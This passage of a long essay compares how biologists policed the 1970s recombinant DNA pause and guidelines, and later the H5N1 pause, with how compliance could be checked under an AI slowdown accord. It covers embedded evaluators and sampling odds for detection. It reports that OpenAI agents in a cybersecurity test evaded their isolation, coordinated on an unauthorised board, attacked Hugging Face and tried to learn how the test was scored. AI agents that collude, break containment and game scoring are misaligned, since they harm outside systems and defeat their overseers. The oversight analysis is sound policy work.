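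Cohen wanted to keep the work quiet until he and Boyer had published it, but in June Boyer described it at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal meeting in New Hampshire. Fredrickson (1991) writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that two researchers took their worries to the chairs the same afternoon. The next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. By then, according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists requesting plasmids were planning the same tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

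Berg's committee published its recommendations in *Science* on 26 July 1974, in a letter titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It had eleven signatories. Cohen and Boyer had not been at the April meeting, but Cohen threatened to write his own letter when he heard that no plasmid expert had been there, and Berg invited both men to sign. As a result, the main suppliers of both tools had publicly agreed to the pause. The committee treated some experiments more strictly than others:

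| Experiment | Request |
| --- | --- |
| Making new self-copying plasmids that might bring antibiotic resistance or toxin production to bacterial strains that lack it | Defer |
| Making new plasmids that combine resistance to several medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with that combination already exist in nature | Defer |
| Joining any DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to self-copying DNA, such as a plasmid or another virus's DNA | Defer |
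| Joining animal DNA to the DNA of a plasmid or a bacterial virus | "Carefully weighed", and not "undertaken lightly" |

Biologists could therefore go on cloning frog or fruit-fly genes, as long as they thought about it first. Grace (2015), who looks for AI safety lessons in the episode in *The Asilomar Conference*, notes that the committee kept its list short partly so that others would accept it. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The committee called for an international meeting early in 1975 and asked NIH to set up a group to study the risks and write guidelines. It did not ask anyone to sign a pledge, report on their own work or check anyone else's.

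The wording left some doubt about whether scientists should stop experiments already under way. The committee asked them to defer the listed work but ended by asking them "not to initiate" it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, took the stricter view. In a 16-page memorandum to hundreds of colleagues, he promised to stop experiments he had already begun, which would have made it hard to resume them quietly.

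### Why cheating was unattractive

The leading researchers in the field knew one another from conferences and reviewed one another's papers and grant applications, so anyone who broke the pause risked losing the respect of people who could decide whether to fund their next project. They were also better judges of their colleagues' experiments than of their own. Grace reports that Berg and two other leading biologists all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be.

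Requests for shared materials gave advance warning of planned experiments. *Self-Regulation re: Molecular Cloning Experiments* (1974), a memo evidently by Cohen, was written a month after the Berg letter. It explains that for almost a year pSC101 was the only plasmid shown to work for cloning foreign DNA. Before sending it to other scientists, Cohen made them promise not to put DNA from tumour viruses or human disease viruses into bacteria, not to create combinations of antibiotic resistance unknown in nature, and not to pass the plasmid on. As far as he knew, they had all kept their promises, but he admitted that he could not enforce them. A supplier in his position can find out what people are planning and refuse to help, but after sending the plasmid he has to take their word for what they do with it.

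Biologists had already broken promises of this kind. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, was studying hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus, which he thought might be dangerous. NIH agreed to share such viruses only with scientists who signed a memorandum of understanding, and Fredrickson records that "a number of the researchers failed to live up to the agreement". Lewis also found that pressure from colleagues could work against caution. At a meeting in 1971, James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, complained that Lewis had not shared his hybrids and listed the ways he could force Lewis to share them.

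Publication was a stronger restraint, because a scientist could get credit for a forbidden experiment only by publishing it, which would reveal the violation. But journals were slow. Cohen and Boyer succeeded in March 1973 and published in November. They and a colleague had cloned frog DNA by October 1973, and that work appeared in print the following May. These delays of seven or eight months were about as long as the whole pause, so a forbidden experiment done in August 1974 would probably not have appeared in print until after the pause had ended. A scientist could also have waited to publish and claimed to have done the work after the pause. The claim would have been believable, because Cohen and Boyer had needed only a few months.

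Waiting was also fairly cheap, because the meeting was only months away and competitors were waiting too.

### Asilomar ends the pause

About 150 scientists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California on 24 February 1975. On the second day Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months. On the last morning the British biologist Sydney Brenner proposed a vote on a statement that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that "the pause is over". The statement passed overwhelmingly. Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, then voted against the organisers' full set of recommendations.

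*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to passing through air locks and showering on the way out. A few experiments stayed off limits, including cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Most work with animal viruses could resume only with weakened bacteria or plasmids unable to spread outside the laboratory, which scientists were still developing. Some researchers therefore waited much longer than seven months. Watson later remembered a delay of a couple of years.

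The new rules were harder for colleagues to check. During the pause, they had only needed to find out whether someone had done a certain experiment. Now they also had to know which strain of bacteria the scientist had used and what kind of room the work was done in. A published paper might name the strain, but it would hardly prove that the laboratory had kept its doors shut and its air filters working. NIH adopted the recommendations the day after the conference as interim rules for the laboratories it funded, and its 1976 guidelines made research institutions partly responsible for checking compliance.

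### Was the pause "universally observed"?

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that the pause "was universally observed". *The recombinant DNA controversy* used the same words twenty years after Asilomar (Berg and Singer, 1995), and Grace repeats the claim, citing that paper. None of these accounts mentions a survey of laboratories, an inspection or a search of notebooks. As far as anyone can trace, the claim rests on the memory of two of the conference's organisers. They were well placed to hear rumours of violations, but the pause was also their own achievement. Cook-Deegan's wording, that no violations are known, is safer.

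Few people could check whether laboratories were keeping to the pause. In France, the government's research agency imposed it through grant reviews, so the agency at least saw what laboratories were planning. Five Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference, and their spokesman agreed with its outcome, but Western scientists could not observe the secret Soviet weapons programme, which later used recombinant DNA.

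Even within Stanford, scientists could miss each other's experiments. John Morrow, the colleague who cloned frog DNA with Cohen and Boyer in 1973, was Berg's graduate student. Yi found that Berg learned of the experiment only after it was finished, although Cohen's department was just down the hall, and that he was quite upset. Morrow had broken no rule, since the Berg letter came months later. But if Berg could miss an experiment by his own student, a biologist in Paris or Edinburgh was unlikely to notice a forbidden one in California.

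Yi also shows that important news could take a long time to reach the field. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, had noticed a newspaper article about the frog experiment. Cohen gave the university a formal description of the invention in June 1974, a month before the Berg letter appeared, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November, in the middle of the pause. The application did not breach the pause, because the invention came from work Cohen and Boyer had already done, but it meant that Stanford was claiming ownership of a technique while some of its best-known scientists were telling everyone else to go slow with it.

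Stanford's lawyer needed the original papers' co-authors to sign away any claim to the invention. Morrow refused, and wrote to Berg in January 1975 to complain. Robert Helling, another co-author, also refused, and when Helling asked Cohen about the application at Asilomar, Cohen wouldn't discuss it. According to Yi, most researchers in the field did not know about the patent before or during the conference. Berg did, but he worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Even at this early stage, commercial interests had given some of the field's leading members a reason to keep quiet.

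Given how little the committee had asked for, the pause probably held, or very nearly. But its success is weak evidence that colleagues would have caught someone who broke it, since it's possible that nobody did.

### The H5N1 pause

The flu pause began with two 2011 studies in ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam introduced three mutations into the virus, then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, until it spread between the animals through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin put a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic, and the hybrid also spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers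 recommended that journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They agreed to stop research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and not to experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They would continue testing viruses found in nature. The pause was meant to give governments time to discuss the work and researchers time to explain its benefits.

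The 60-day pause was due to end on 20 March, but in February a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva supported extending it, without setting an end date. The US advisers changed their minds about the papers in March, and journals had published both in full by the end of June. The pause on new experiments continued until 23 January 2013, when 40 researchers declared it over. But they told colleagues to keep waiting in countries that had not yet decided on conditions for the work, including the United States, and in US-funded laboratories abroad. The US government announced its conditions a month later, and in 2014 it paused funding for a wider range of virus experiments.

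This pause was easier to keep than the one in 1974. Few groups had the high-containment laboratories, ferrets and expertise to do the experiments, and the heads of the two groups that had already done them were among the signatories. Those two groups gave up only follow-up studies and could still publish the papers that would win them credit for the discovery. Scientists in other countries could not see inside a flu laboratory, but its staff would have known about a forbidden experiment, and the agency funding it might have too. The pause depended heavily on who signed, though, because a laboratory whose head had not signed had made no promise.

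### Could AI companies watch one another?

An AI slowdown would start with a clear advantage because few developers can train a frontier model. Five of them signed the White House accord in September 2026. The small number of developers makes the field more like H5N1 research than recombinant DNA research. Berg told Grace that better methods and commercially available materials soon put recombinant DNA experiments within reach of a high school class. But the accord includes no Chinese developers, and having few competitors is less reassuring when some of them answer to rival governments.

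AI companies keep much more secret than biologists did. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the hardware and the training method. Anthropic's redactions from METR's October 2026 assessment likewise kept useful details from competitors. Biologists published their methods to win credit for them, but an AI company that does the same may lose its lead.

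The rewards also differ, which is probably the most serious problem. A biologist gained little from a forbidden experiment until the result was public, but a company that secretly trained a better model could use it for its own research the same day. Anthropic already uses a system internally that it has not released. Far more money is also involved. In April 1976, more than a year after the pause ended, Boyer helped found Genentech to make drugs with the new technique. The leading AI companies already earn billions of dollars a year and compete for the same customers.

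Staff movement between companies is one condition that does hold in 2026. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon worked at both companies before he left the industry. California law voids most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Each company therefore has people who know how the others used to work and who may still have friends there. But trade-secret law limits what they can pass on, and many employees own shares that could lose value if their company were caught. Their knowledge also goes out of date, so an engineer who left in March may not know what her old company is training in September.

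Competitors can learn a good deal by testing models as soon as they are released. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the full reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way, and published an account of how it was trained. So competitors can learn from a release what is possible, which may prompt them to work out how to do it. They learn much less about how or when the company trained its model. For example, outsiders greatly overestimated the computing power behind most of the Claude models of 2026, even though they could use them.

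The delay between training and release also makes violations harder for competitors to detect. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. If a company broke a seven-month pause on its first day and waited that long to release the result, its competitors would see nothing until the pause was over. Competitors would also have fewer models to test if companies held back new ones for safety, as Anthropic has begun to do.

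The biologists had to trust one another for seven months, and one of the men who had called for the pause wanted to end it early. If a limit on the pace of AI lasted for years, every unexpectedly good model would make competitors wonder whether its developer had cheated or just had a better idea, and they couldn't find out by testing the model.

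## Oversight from inside the institution: biosafety committees and embedded AI evaluators

On 23 June 1976 NIH announced written rules for recombinant DNA research and left much of the checking to the universities and institutes that did the work. Each had to set up a committee to certify its own laboratories. Committee members could inspect equipment such as air filters in person, which a competitor in another city could not do, but most of them worked for the institution they were checking. Since October 2026, AI companies have been trying a different arrangement, giving outside evaluators desks and computer accounts.

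### The rules of 1976

Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explained to her fellow scientists that each permitted experiment had two grades, a P level for the laboratory and an EK level for the bacteria.

| Level | Laboratory | Some of the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | An ordinary one, open to visitors | Scientists could still suck liquid into a pipette by mouth |
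| P2 | An ordinary one, with a steam steriliser in the building | Doors shut, laboratory coats on, no pipetting by mouth, no children under 12 |
| P3 | Set apart by air locks or double doors, with air flowing inwards | Gloves on, and open vessels only inside a safety cabinet |
| P4 | A separate building or a sealed area | A change of clothes on the way in, a shower on the way out, all waste sterilised |

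EK stands for *E. coli* K-12, the strain that most gene cloners used. EK1 meant the ordinary strain, which seldom settles in the human gut. EK2 meant a weakened version, and the National Library of Medicine gives the standard as one survivor outside the laboratory in 100 million. EK3 added animal tests to confirm this. Stronger physical containment could make up for weaker biological containment, and vice versa, so scientists could clone fragments of primate DNA at P3 with EK3 or at P4 with EK2. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so anyone who wanted to clone fragments of human DNA had to find one of the few P4 laboratories.

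The guidelines prohibited some experiments, including cloning the genes for botulinum toxin or snake venom and releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment. A national body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, advised NIH on the rules. In July 1976, 13 of its 14 members were scientists, several of whom worked with recombinant DNA, and the other taught public affairs. Its chairman, DeWitt Stetten, was also NIH's deputy director for science.

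Suppose a scientist in January 1977 wanted to put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. The experiment was not on the prohibited list, so the containment she needed depended on the source of her DNA. A mixture of fragments from a non-primate mammal required P3 physical containment and EK2 biological containment. She could lower one of the two grades by a step if she purified the insulin DNA to 99 per cent and showed that it contained no harmful genes, but this was hard because nobody had yet isolated the gene.

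Next she needed a carrier, the plasmid or virus that takes the gene into a bacterium and gets it copied. For EK2 work, the NIH director had to certify the carrier and the bacterium together, on the national committee's advice. So far he had certified one weakened strain with either of two plasmids, pSC101 or pCR1, and one virus.

Her university's committee would examine the laboratory and certify that it met P3. She would estimate the hazard in her grant application, and the scientists who reviewed it for NIH would check her estimate. If they couldn't agree with her, they would refer the question to the national committee or to NIH's Office of Recombinant DNA Activities. She also had to promise to work within the guidelines by signing a memorandum of understanding and agreement, which her university sent to NIH. Once she had isolated the gene and shown that it was harmless, she could move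 the work down to P2 and EK1. Her published paper was supposed to describe the containment she had used.

The university's biosafety committee saw the laboratory and NIH read the paperwork, but neither watched the experiment, so only the people in the laboratory knew which plasmid they were using.

The rules also bound only scientists with NIH money until other federal agencies agreed to impose them on their own grant holders (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Companies could ignore them. In 1977 Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) made bacteria produce somatostatin, a small hormone. It sent NIH no agreement for the work, on the ground that Genentech had paid for it.

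### The insulin gene at UCSF

The rat insulin experiment produced the first known breach of the guidelines. Cook-Deegan describes the experiment and reprints part of a 1995 judgment in which the court reconstructed the events from notebooks, letters and testimony.

Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the United States for six months, was trying to clone the gene in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF. Groups at Harvard and the City of Hope hospital were trying to clone it too. Ullrich's colleagues wanted to use pBR322, a plasmid from Boyer's laboratory that was easier to work with than the certified ones. The national committee met from 15 to 17 January 1977 and approved pBR322 provisionally, pending more safety data. Boyer telephoned the news from Miami to Raymond Rodriguez, one of the plasmid's designers, who telephoned Ullrich. By then, nobody was distinguishing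 the committee's approval from the director's certification, which had not happened. Ullrich told William Rutter, the head of the biochemistry department, that he was going ahead, and Rutter agreed without checking. Another researcher, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the rat gene for growth hormone.

At a laboratory meeting on 4 February, Ullrich and others learned that they could not yet use pBR322. They already had bacteria that seemed to contain the insulin gene. They made no more, but kept growing and analysing the ones they had until at least 3 March. William Gartland, who ran NIH's recombinant DNA office, told Goodman the same thing at a conference in Utah on 1 March, apparently without learning that Goodman's laboratory had been using the plasmid. On 2 March, Ullrich confirmed that he had cloned the gene, the first from any mammal.

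Goodman then approached two companies, Eli Lilly and Genentech. His notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March include the words "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." Between 16 and 19 March Rutter telephoned Stetten. Rutter later testified that he had meant "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". They decided that UCSF would destroy the bacteria and make no formal report. Ullrich disposed of them on 19 March. Stetten seems to have forgotten the call until October.

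NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. Only three weeks later, Rutter sent the journal *Science* a paper that named pMB9 as the carrier for the insulin gene. He and Goodman announced the result at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the earlier clones, and the university applied for a patent on 27 May.

UCSF's biosafety committee knew nothing until May, when its chairman, David Martin, heard rumours through a technician in Rutter's laboratory. He asked Rutter and Goodman about them and told the committee on 3 June. The committee got so few details that it did not realise there had been a violation, and it did not notify NIH.

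On 9 September Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, telephoned Gartland to ask about the plasmid. Gartland's office had apparently not heard of the breach until then, seven months after Ullrich and his colleagues had recognised it. Wade's article appeared on 30 September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* reported soon afterwards that other scientists wondered how the Californians had worked so fast under the rules, since a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. On 8 November a Senate subcommittee took Rutter and Boyer through the events step by step. The chairman, Adlai Stevenson III, warned them that if Congress now passed a law, they would have brought it on all their colleagues.

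The judgment came in a patent suit that the university had brought against Lilly. Walter Gilbert, who had led the competing group at Harvard, compared the published paper with Ullrich's notebook. A cloned fragment can begin and end at many points, so two separate experiments are unlikely to yield a set of identical fragments. Three fragments in the paper began and ended exactly where three clones made with pBR322 did. Gilbert accepted that one match might be a coincidence, but not the others. The judge concluded that the data in the paper came from the forbidden plasmid and that Rutter had not been candid with the senators about commercial interest in the work. Rutter and Goodman denied keeping the DNA, and Cook-Deegan cautions that several facts remained in dispute. In *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), the Federal Circuit reversed the ruling that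 the patent was unenforceable.

UCSF's committee knew so little that it hardly had the chance to protect its employer, which is the usual worry about such committees. The university did have a famous result and a potentially valuable patent at stake. The committee's only lead came from a technician, and the chairman followed it up by asking the two men who had most to lose. He could have looked in Ullrich's notebook instead, where the plasmid was recorded, and compared it with the only two certified plasmids. Nobody had the job of checking the notebook, but someone reading it in February would have found the breach in minutes.

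NIH had its own reasons to be discreet. Congress was considering bills to regulate recombinant DNA, and Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director, wanted to keep the rules flexible and leave most of the reviewing to universities. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach that spring might have led to a stricter system. None of the bills passed. There is no sign that Stetten kept quiet for this reason, but he was deputy director of the agency that would have been embarrassed, and he chaired the committee whose rule UCSF had broken.

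### The missing agreement at Harvard

The Harvard case that led NIH to freeze a scientist's grant began with a complaint from inside the laboratory. Charles Thomas, a biochemist at Harvard Medical School, had sat on the national committee that proposed the guidelines. Takeshita's *Faculty, Students Advise NIH On New Gene Research Rules* reported that he called them "excessively cautious". According to Hays's *NIH Restores Funding to Former Harvard Scientist*, a graduate student reported that Thomas was doing P3 experiments in a P2 laboratory. Leslie Dach of the Environmental Defense Fund then requested NIH's records under the Freedom of Information Act, and NIH discovered that it had no agreement from Thomas on file.

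Dahl (1977), in *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form*, reported that Thomas had given the document to Harvard on 2 November 1977, almost two weeks before the deadline, but that it did not reach NIH until 9 December. NIH sent three people to investigate and stopped him from spending his grant on recombinant DNA, though he could use the money for other research. In June 1978 it restored his funding and blamed itself, Harvard and Thomas for the confusion. Investigators had interviewed the people in his laboratory, and none said he had broken the safety rules.

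Harvard's biosafety committee did fairly well here. The ventilation in Thomas's laboratory was not good enough for P3, and he never got the certificate. He had tried to hurry the committee by claiming that NIH was withholding his grants until it approved the laboratory, and he later admitted that he "misspoke". The committee did not give in, but such committees are vulnerable to this kind of pressure because refusing a certificate may cost their own university money. Harvard's investigation also cleared Thomas, though Konrad Bloch, who led it, acknowledged that its account differed from NIH's on some facts. NIH's finding was worth more to Thomas because a sceptic had little reason to trust an inquiry by the university that was under suspicion.

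Neither university's committee discovered the problem itself. The leads came from a technician, a graduate student, a reporter and an environmental group. The environmental group could ask for the file only because NIH is a federal agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which gives nobody the right to see a private company's records.

### The case that the system worked

In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) regard the guidelines as the start of four decades of successful self-regulation. They wrote after the lapses behind the 2014 funding pause had convinced many people that scientists could not police themselves. They credit the scientists of the 1970s with a willingness to pause exciting work, concern for public health and an openness to outsiders that they think no field has matched since.

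LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the national committee, gives more practical reasons in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Federal agencies paid for most of the research, so scientists knew that breaking the rules could cost them their grants. The committee met in public and published its papers, and from late 1978 its members represented a much wider range of opinion. When Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, broke the rules in 1980, Fredrickson imposed the rather harsh penalties that investigators recommended. Walters estimates that the episode as a whole delayed the science by at most two or three years.

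All this probably kept most scientists within the rules. But the absence of accidents is poor evidence of that, because the organisms turned out to be far less dangerous than people had feared, and someone could have broken the rules often without doing any harm. The plasmid that UCSF was not allowed to use was safer than the approved ones.

Openness also became harder once companies were involved. When Genentech and Lilly began voluntarily submitting proposals around 1980, the committee had to decide whether to discuss them in private to protect trade secrets. Walters thinks there are good theoretical arguments for separating oversight from funding, and would have such a committee report to a cabinet secretary or an independent agency.

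### Evaluators inside AI companies

Under Amodei's plan of September 2026, embedded evaluators check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments. They also report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

The comparison with bank examiners makes the AI plan look stronger than it is. Resident examiners at the largest American banks work for government agencies, which have a legal right to see a bank's records and can order it to change what it does. The bank can't remove the examiners. Even so, JPMorgan Chase lost more than six billion dollars in 2012 on trades made in its London office while dozens of examiners were working inside the bank.

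The best argument for putting evaluators inside AI companies is that the most dangerous events may happen long before a model is released. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people in charge of them, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have usually tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals nothing about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and Apollo says that safety often depends on these.

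Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting company, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does.

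OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Under the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods meant to control them or their successors. They will study training, testing and the company's internal use of its models, within agreed limits on access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord rather than that promise.

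The Accord requires less. Outside evaluators are among its four layers of checks, but Basu reports no penalty for a company that neglects any of them. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, was satisfied that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment. A law could let each company pick its own evaluators, or a public agency could appoint them, as happens with banks. Only public appointment would stop a company from replacing an awkward evaluator with a friendlier one. The European Union's AI Act already gives the European Commission some of this power. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, and it can demand access to the model and its source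 code and fine a company that refuses. But these powers are for investigating particular models and don't give anyone a permanent place inside the company.

### METR and the Hugging Face break-in

METR had already shown what outsiders can find out when a company gives them access. In August 2026 it published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

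OpenAI could have published the same figures, but readers would have wondered whether it was downplaying the incident. METR also gave an account of the agents' motives, which nobody at Hugging Face could have worked out from the damage alone. The account changed how people saw the incident. Amodei linked to METR's findings when he called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective" and argued for slowing down.

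METR knew where to start, though, because it had a target, a date and an organisation that had been attacked. A company that trains a model sooner than it promised does not break into anyone's computers, so its competitors may never learn that there is anything to investigate. Evaluators already working inside the company would have a better chance of finding out. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An evaluator working among the staff might have heard those warnings at the time.

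### Who pays, who appoints and who can publish

Under Anthropic's policy, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a nonprofit, meets this standard fairly easily. Accenture is a harder case because it also earns money by helping other businesses use Anthropic's models. Evaluators can also lose independence in smaller ways, for example if they rely on the company's own AI tools to search its records or if their staff hope to work there.

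The companies still appoint their own evaluators, as Anthropic did with METR and OpenAI did with its four assessors. No law obliges either company to keep them, so a company might not renew its agreement with an evaluator that makes trouble. Apollo's pilot ends after four months in any case. The biosafety committees were closer to their employers than METR is to Anthropic, but NIH could require a university to have one.

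The evaluators have gained most in what they can publish. Bank examiners generally keep their findings secret and rely on their agency's power to give orders, but AI evaluators have no such power, so their influence depends on what they can tell the public. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's October assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

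These rights are useful because they help readers interpret what an evaluator does not say. If METR reports that it could not discuss the evidence for a conclusion, readers know how far they are relying on its word. UCSF's committee had no such rights, so when it sent NIH no report in June 1977, NIH could not tell whether there was no problem or the committee had not been told of one.

### Would an evaluator see a broken pace limit?

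Whether embedded evaluators would detect a breach depends on how large it is and how honestly the company keeps its records. Suppose a company runs 5,000 substantial computing jobs a month and evaluators examine a random 5 per cent of them. If three jobs break the agreement, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³). The chance rises to 64 per cent if 20 jobs break it, and to 95 per cent if 60 do. A long research programme would therefore be hard to hide, but a single forbidden experiment would probably go undetected. Evaluators could improve the odds by examining all the largest jobs, since a full training run is far too big to look like routine work.

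This assumes that the evaluators recognise a violation when they see one. UCSF's paper in *Science* named a certified plasmid, so a reader who trusted it would have found nothing wrong. An AI company could similarly describe a forbidden training run as a test of new chips. Gilbert detected the false claim by comparing the paper with a notebook that Ullrich had kept for his own use. Evaluators can likewise check the stated purpose of a job against the engineers' messages, the code they ran and the resulting model. They need to be able to retrieve these records themselves, because a company that prepares a file for them can make its contents consistent.

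An AI company leaves many more records than a biology laboratory did in 1977, especially when AI agents do the work and a computer logs each step. Six people can read very few of them. They would need software to search the rest and employees willing to tell them where to look. They would also have to work quickly, because fifteen of Anthropic's 14-day waiting periods could pass if they took as long to hear of a breach as NIH did in 1977.

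Reporting a breach may be harder than finding it. The fact that a company had trained or used a model too early would be non-public information, which Anthropic could have redacted under the terms of METR's October assessment. METR could then have said only that the redaction removed something important to its findings. A competitor reading that would not know whether Anthropic had broken a slowdown agreement or was protecting a trade secret. Companies that agreed on a pace limit could avoid this by giving evaluators the right to publish one sentence, which nobody may redact, stating whether the company has kept to the limit.

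## Controlling money and supplies: research grants and AI chips

An embedded evaluator can report that a company has broken a rule but can't make the company stop. A supplier of something the company needs has more power, because it can ask questions before each delivery and withhold the next one if the answers are unsatisfactory. NIH used its grants this way against a physician in Los Angeles in the early 1980s, and it mostly worked. About forty years later, NIH tried to get laboratory records from a research institute in Wuhan and received none. AI companies hardly need government grants, but they need chips, computing power and customers.

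### Martin Cline's experiments abroad

Martin Cline, head of haematology at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), hoped to treat inherited blood diseases by putting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. In May 1979 he asked UCLA's committee on human experiments to approve a trial. A year later the committee had not decided. Cline had promised to cut the DNA into fragments first, so that it would no longer count as recombinant and the university's biosafety committee would have no reason to review the trial. Cook-Deegan thinks cutting the DNA made the treatment less likely to work and arguably more dangerous.

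In July 1980 Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Naples, both with thalassaemia, a disease in which the body makes too little haemoglobin. He used recombinant DNA, although he had told both patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not. The Israeli reviewers had asked UCLA and NIH whether the work fell under the American guidelines. UCLA's committee rejected his proposal the day after he finished in Naples.

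NIH learned none of this from its grant paperwork. Rumours spread among blood specialists and reached an NIH scientist who was interested in gene therapy. He told NIH's hospital bioethicist, John Fletcher, who tracked Cline down by telephone at a hotel in Montreal. Cline denied everything. On 8 September the head of NIH's office for human experiments wrote to the chancellor of UCLA to ask whether the story was true. A private doctor with private money could have said nothing more, but UCLA had promised in writing to follow the federal rules and NIH was one of its main funders, so the university could hardly ignore the question. In October it sent NIH a report that included Cline's own account. The Los Angeles Times broke the story the same month.

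An NIH committee asked UCLA and Cline further questions three times before finishing its investigation in May 1981. *UCLA School of Medicine* (1982), the Departmental Appeals Board's ruling on Cline's appeal, describes the penalties. NIH withheld $162,283 due to him for continuing one grant and put conditions on all his others. It also required him to get its approval before any new experiment on people or with recombinant DNA. (Cook-Deegan writes that several grants ended early, but the board, which had NIH's file, lists only one.) Cline resigned as head of haematology, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to his grant applications. One of NIH's advisers thought the loss of the grant too harsh, but the board upheld it.

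The grant that Cline lost was for experiments on mice. He applied for it about two weeks before he treated the first patient, and wrote in the application that human trials "must await the results" of the mouse work. He paid for the treatments abroad mainly with UCLA's own money, although NIH had supported the early stages. The guidelines still applied, because they covered all recombinant DNA work at a university that took NIH money for such research. A funder can therefore punish work it didn't pay for, as long as the offender wants its money for something else.

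NIH did not withdraw the money until eighteen months after the treatments, which was soon enough to warn other physicians but far too late to interrupt the experiments. Its grants gave it the power to demand an answer once it knew what to ask, but it heard of the experiments only through gossip among scientists.

### The growth limit in Wuhan

In 2014 NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study which bat coronaviruses might infect people. The grant was worth about $3.7 million by 2020. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a subaward. NIH had no direct relationship with the institute and relied on EcoHealth to monitor it.

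In May 2016, during the funding pause on gain-of-function research, NIH's infectious disease institute warned EcoHealth that the pause might cover its plan to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth replied that the hybrids were highly unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop if any of them grew much better than expected. NIH accepted this and set the limit at ten times the parent virus's growth, or one log. If a parent virus reached 100,000 particles per millilitre and the hybrid reached 2 million, a twentyfold increase (about 1.3 logs), EcoHealth would have to stop.

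A number like this is far easier to apply than "reasonably anticipated", but the condition did not specify which cells or animals to infect, or how long to wait before measuring. A hybrid could be twenty times ahead of its parent on the second day but level with it on the sixth. The wording also kept changing, as shown in the *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), in which HHS, the US health department that includes NIH, sets out its case against EcoHealth.

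| Award notice | What triggered the condition | What EcoHealth had to do |
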